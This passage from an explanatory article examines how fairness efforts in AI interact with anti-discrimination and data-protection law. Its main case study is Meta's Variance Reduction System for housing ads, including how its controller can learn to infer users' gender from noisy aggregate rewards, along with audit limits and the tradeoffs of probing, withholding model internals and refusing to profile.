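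Disparate impact still matters outside these agencies. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* points out that an executive order generally doesn't change the law and that courts ultimately decide what a statute covers. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states apply the doctrine under their own laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The 1991 act that banned separate cutoffs also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, which covers employment, so an agency can't repeal it.

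A credit card company therefore has less reason under federal law to close racial gaps than it did in 2024, but disparate treatment is still banned. If its fairness training produces a model that adjusts for inferred race, the company takes on a legal risk for less legal benefit than before. Employers and mortgage lenders still have to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

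Lohaus and colleagues note that European law gives developers more freedom to correct unequal outcomes, but getting the necessary data can be harder. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing data that reveals a person's racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex and age are subject only to the GDPR's ordinary rules, so a company can usually check for gender bias more easily than for racial bias.

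Inferred traits can count as sensitive data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could fall under the prohibition on processing sensitive data, because the name might reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though customers might be buying them for someone else. By the same reasoning, a record that an applicant is probably Black would be sensitive even if a company guessed it from a surname and address. These rulings don't settle whether a network's internal representation is sensitive data when it merely makes such a guess possible.

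The EU's AI Act contains an exception for processing sensitive personal data to correct bias. It originally covered only providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The European Commission then proposed extending it to providers and deployers (organizations that use AI systems) of all AI systems and models, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only when strictly necessary and clearly limiting its scope, according to the National Law Review.

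The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. They widened the exception but kept the requirement of strict necessity. The exception is now in a new Article 4a, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as allowing such processing only on an exceptional basis. According to DLA Piper, the conditions for a provider of a high-risk system include showing that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be sufficient.

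Digital-rights groups are less satisfied with the result. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) emphasizes that biased AI can harm people with disabilities. A developer can hardly measure that harm without knowing who has a disability, and that information is health data.

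The amendments also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Companies are therefore allowed to use sensitive data to correct bias before many of them have to meet the act's requirements. Permission to use ethnicity data when correcting a model doesn't clearly cover a finished model that estimates every applicant's ethnicity. The National Bar Council of Attorneys-at-Law's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) analyzes a separate proposal, not yet adopted in June 2026, to change the GDPR itself.

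### Meta's system for housing ads

Meta built one of the largest systems that estimate race to improve fairness. In June 2022, the US government alleged that Meta discriminated in choosing who saw housing ads on Facebook and its other platforms. Meta denied liability but agreed, in the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), to develop a Variance Reduction System. The system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who see a housing ad with those of everyone eligible to see it. Meta launched it in January 2023 and extended it to US job and credit ads that year, according to Austin's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

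The difference between the two audiences is called the variance:

variance = ½ · Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's impressions|

An impression is one display of the ad, and people who see more ads count for more in the eligible audience. Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, and these groups receive 10%, 20%, 60% and 10% of the impressions. The variance is ½ · (10 + 0 + 10 + 0) = 10%. Moving a tenth of all impressions from White to Black users would bring it to zero.

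Users report their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes using BISG. A separate tool processes users in batches, adds random noise and returns only totals for each ad. Another model, the controller, then decides whether to raise an ad's bid in the auction to be shown to a particular user. It receives the direction of the ad's current imbalance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the user's activity, but not the user's sex or race. The embedding is computed without inputs that directly contain protected attributes.

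In a two-week test reported in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a controller that could raise or lower bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. When the controller could only raise bids, the reductions were 54% and 30%.

### Learning the group from totals

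The controller's training rewards it for inferring gender, even though it never receives anyone's gender. Suppose an ad has reached too few women. If the controller raises the bid for ten users and the ad reaches seven women and three men, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4, plus noise. The controller doesn't learn which seven were women, but over many batches it can learn which embeddings tend to appear when the reward is high.

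Timmaraju and colleagues train the network to split each batch's total into a contribution from each user, which is +1 for someone in the underserved group and −1 for anyone else. When women are underserved, the best prediction of that contribution is

P(woman | embedding) − P(man | embedding) = 2 · P(woman | embedding) − 1

The controller raises the bid when this number is positive, meaning that the user is more likely to be a woman than a man. Somebody who could run the gender controller on a user's embedding, with the imbalance set to "too few women", could therefore guess that user's gender from whether it raised the bid. Timmaraju and colleagues don't report how accurate such guesses are, but the system could hardly have reduced the gender variance so much if the controller distinguished women from men no better than chance.

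Like the best group-blind rule for parity, Meta's controller adjusts decisions by an estimate of the group, but it learns from noisy totals instead of individual labels. So hiding individual labels from a model during training doesn't necessarily prevent it from learning to infer them.

### What the auditors could see

The settlement required an outside reviewer to check the results. Of the housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to have a variance of 10% or less by gender, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. The reviewer, Guidehouse, verified that Meta met these targets from May to August 2024.

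Meeting the targets doesn't guarantee that more people see the ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without Meta's system. The system reduced the variance, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. The targets are based on impressions, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women can count as progress. Meta could also meet the targets by showing an ad less often to the better-served group. Imana and colleagues also tested splitting an advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

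Court oversight ran through June 27, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It's unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026), an advertiser guide updated in May, still prohibits targeting housing ads by gender or zip code. But those limits apply to what advertisers can select, and the guide doesn't mention the system that adjusts delivery.

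### Separation, totals and noise

Keeping the group estimator separate from the deployed model, as Meta does with BISG, protects the estimates. Employees who work on the controller can't look up a user's estimated race, and the company can restrict access to the estimator or delete its records. But the deployed model can still learn to estimate group membership on its own, as Meta's controller probably does.

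Reporting only totals keeps readers from looking up individuals, but successive reports can still reveal a person's group. If one report shows 400 women among 1,000 people and the next shows 401 among 1,001, the new person is a woman. Totals also make an audit less independent. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's reviewer could recalculate the variance from Meta's figures but had little way to check the figures themselves.

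Adding noise to each total makes such subtraction unreliable. If the noise is typically about 10, a difference of 1 between two reports reveals almost nothing about the new person. Noise hides patterns across many people less well, because independent noise partly cancels out when totals are combined. For a batch of 100 impressions, noise of 10 is a tenth of the total. Over 100 such batches, the noise grows only to about 10 · √100 = 100, or 1% of 10,000 impressions. Meta can therefore still measure an ad's audience, and the controller can still learn how embeddings relate to gender. So noise can hide one person's contribution to the training data without preventing a model from guessing that person's gender later. The noise also makes an outside reviewer's figures less exact.

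### Withholding, probing and refusing

A company can publish a model's decisions and keep its scores and internal representations private. This can block attacks that infer gender from the representations. It doesn't protect people from the company's own staff, and it isn't an option for a model whose weights are public. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from checking whether fairness training has made group membership easier to infer.

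Giving an auditor confidential access would reduce that conflict. Meta's settlement let the reviewer request more information, allowed Meta to require a confidentiality agreement and provided for a court to settle disputes, but in practice the reviewer worked from aggregate data. An agreement about internal representations would need to name both them and the version of the model trained without the fairness step, so that the auditor could compare the two models.

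A developer or auditor who has the model both with and without fairness training could probe each version for race or gender before release, to see whether the training made either easier to detect. If it did, the developer could choose another training method or release only the model's decisions. A high or low probe score would not establish whether the model uses group membership.

Probing also requires group labels, and the trained probe is itself a group classifier that the developer has to protect or delete. In Europe, Article 4a may permit using sensitive data for probing if the developer can show that it is strictly necessary. In the United States, a developer may hesitate to probe a model, because a record that the model distinguishes races could help a plaintiff argue disparate treatment. A rule that protected good-faith testing would reduce that disincentive.

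Chat assistants can also refuse to guess a user's race or gender. Refusal stops the easiest kind of profiling, in which someone pastes in a stranger's messages and asks for the writer's race or gender. It doesn't remove the assistant's estimate or stop it from shaping other answers, such as stories about the user's culture. If the weights are public, someone can train a probe instead of asking.
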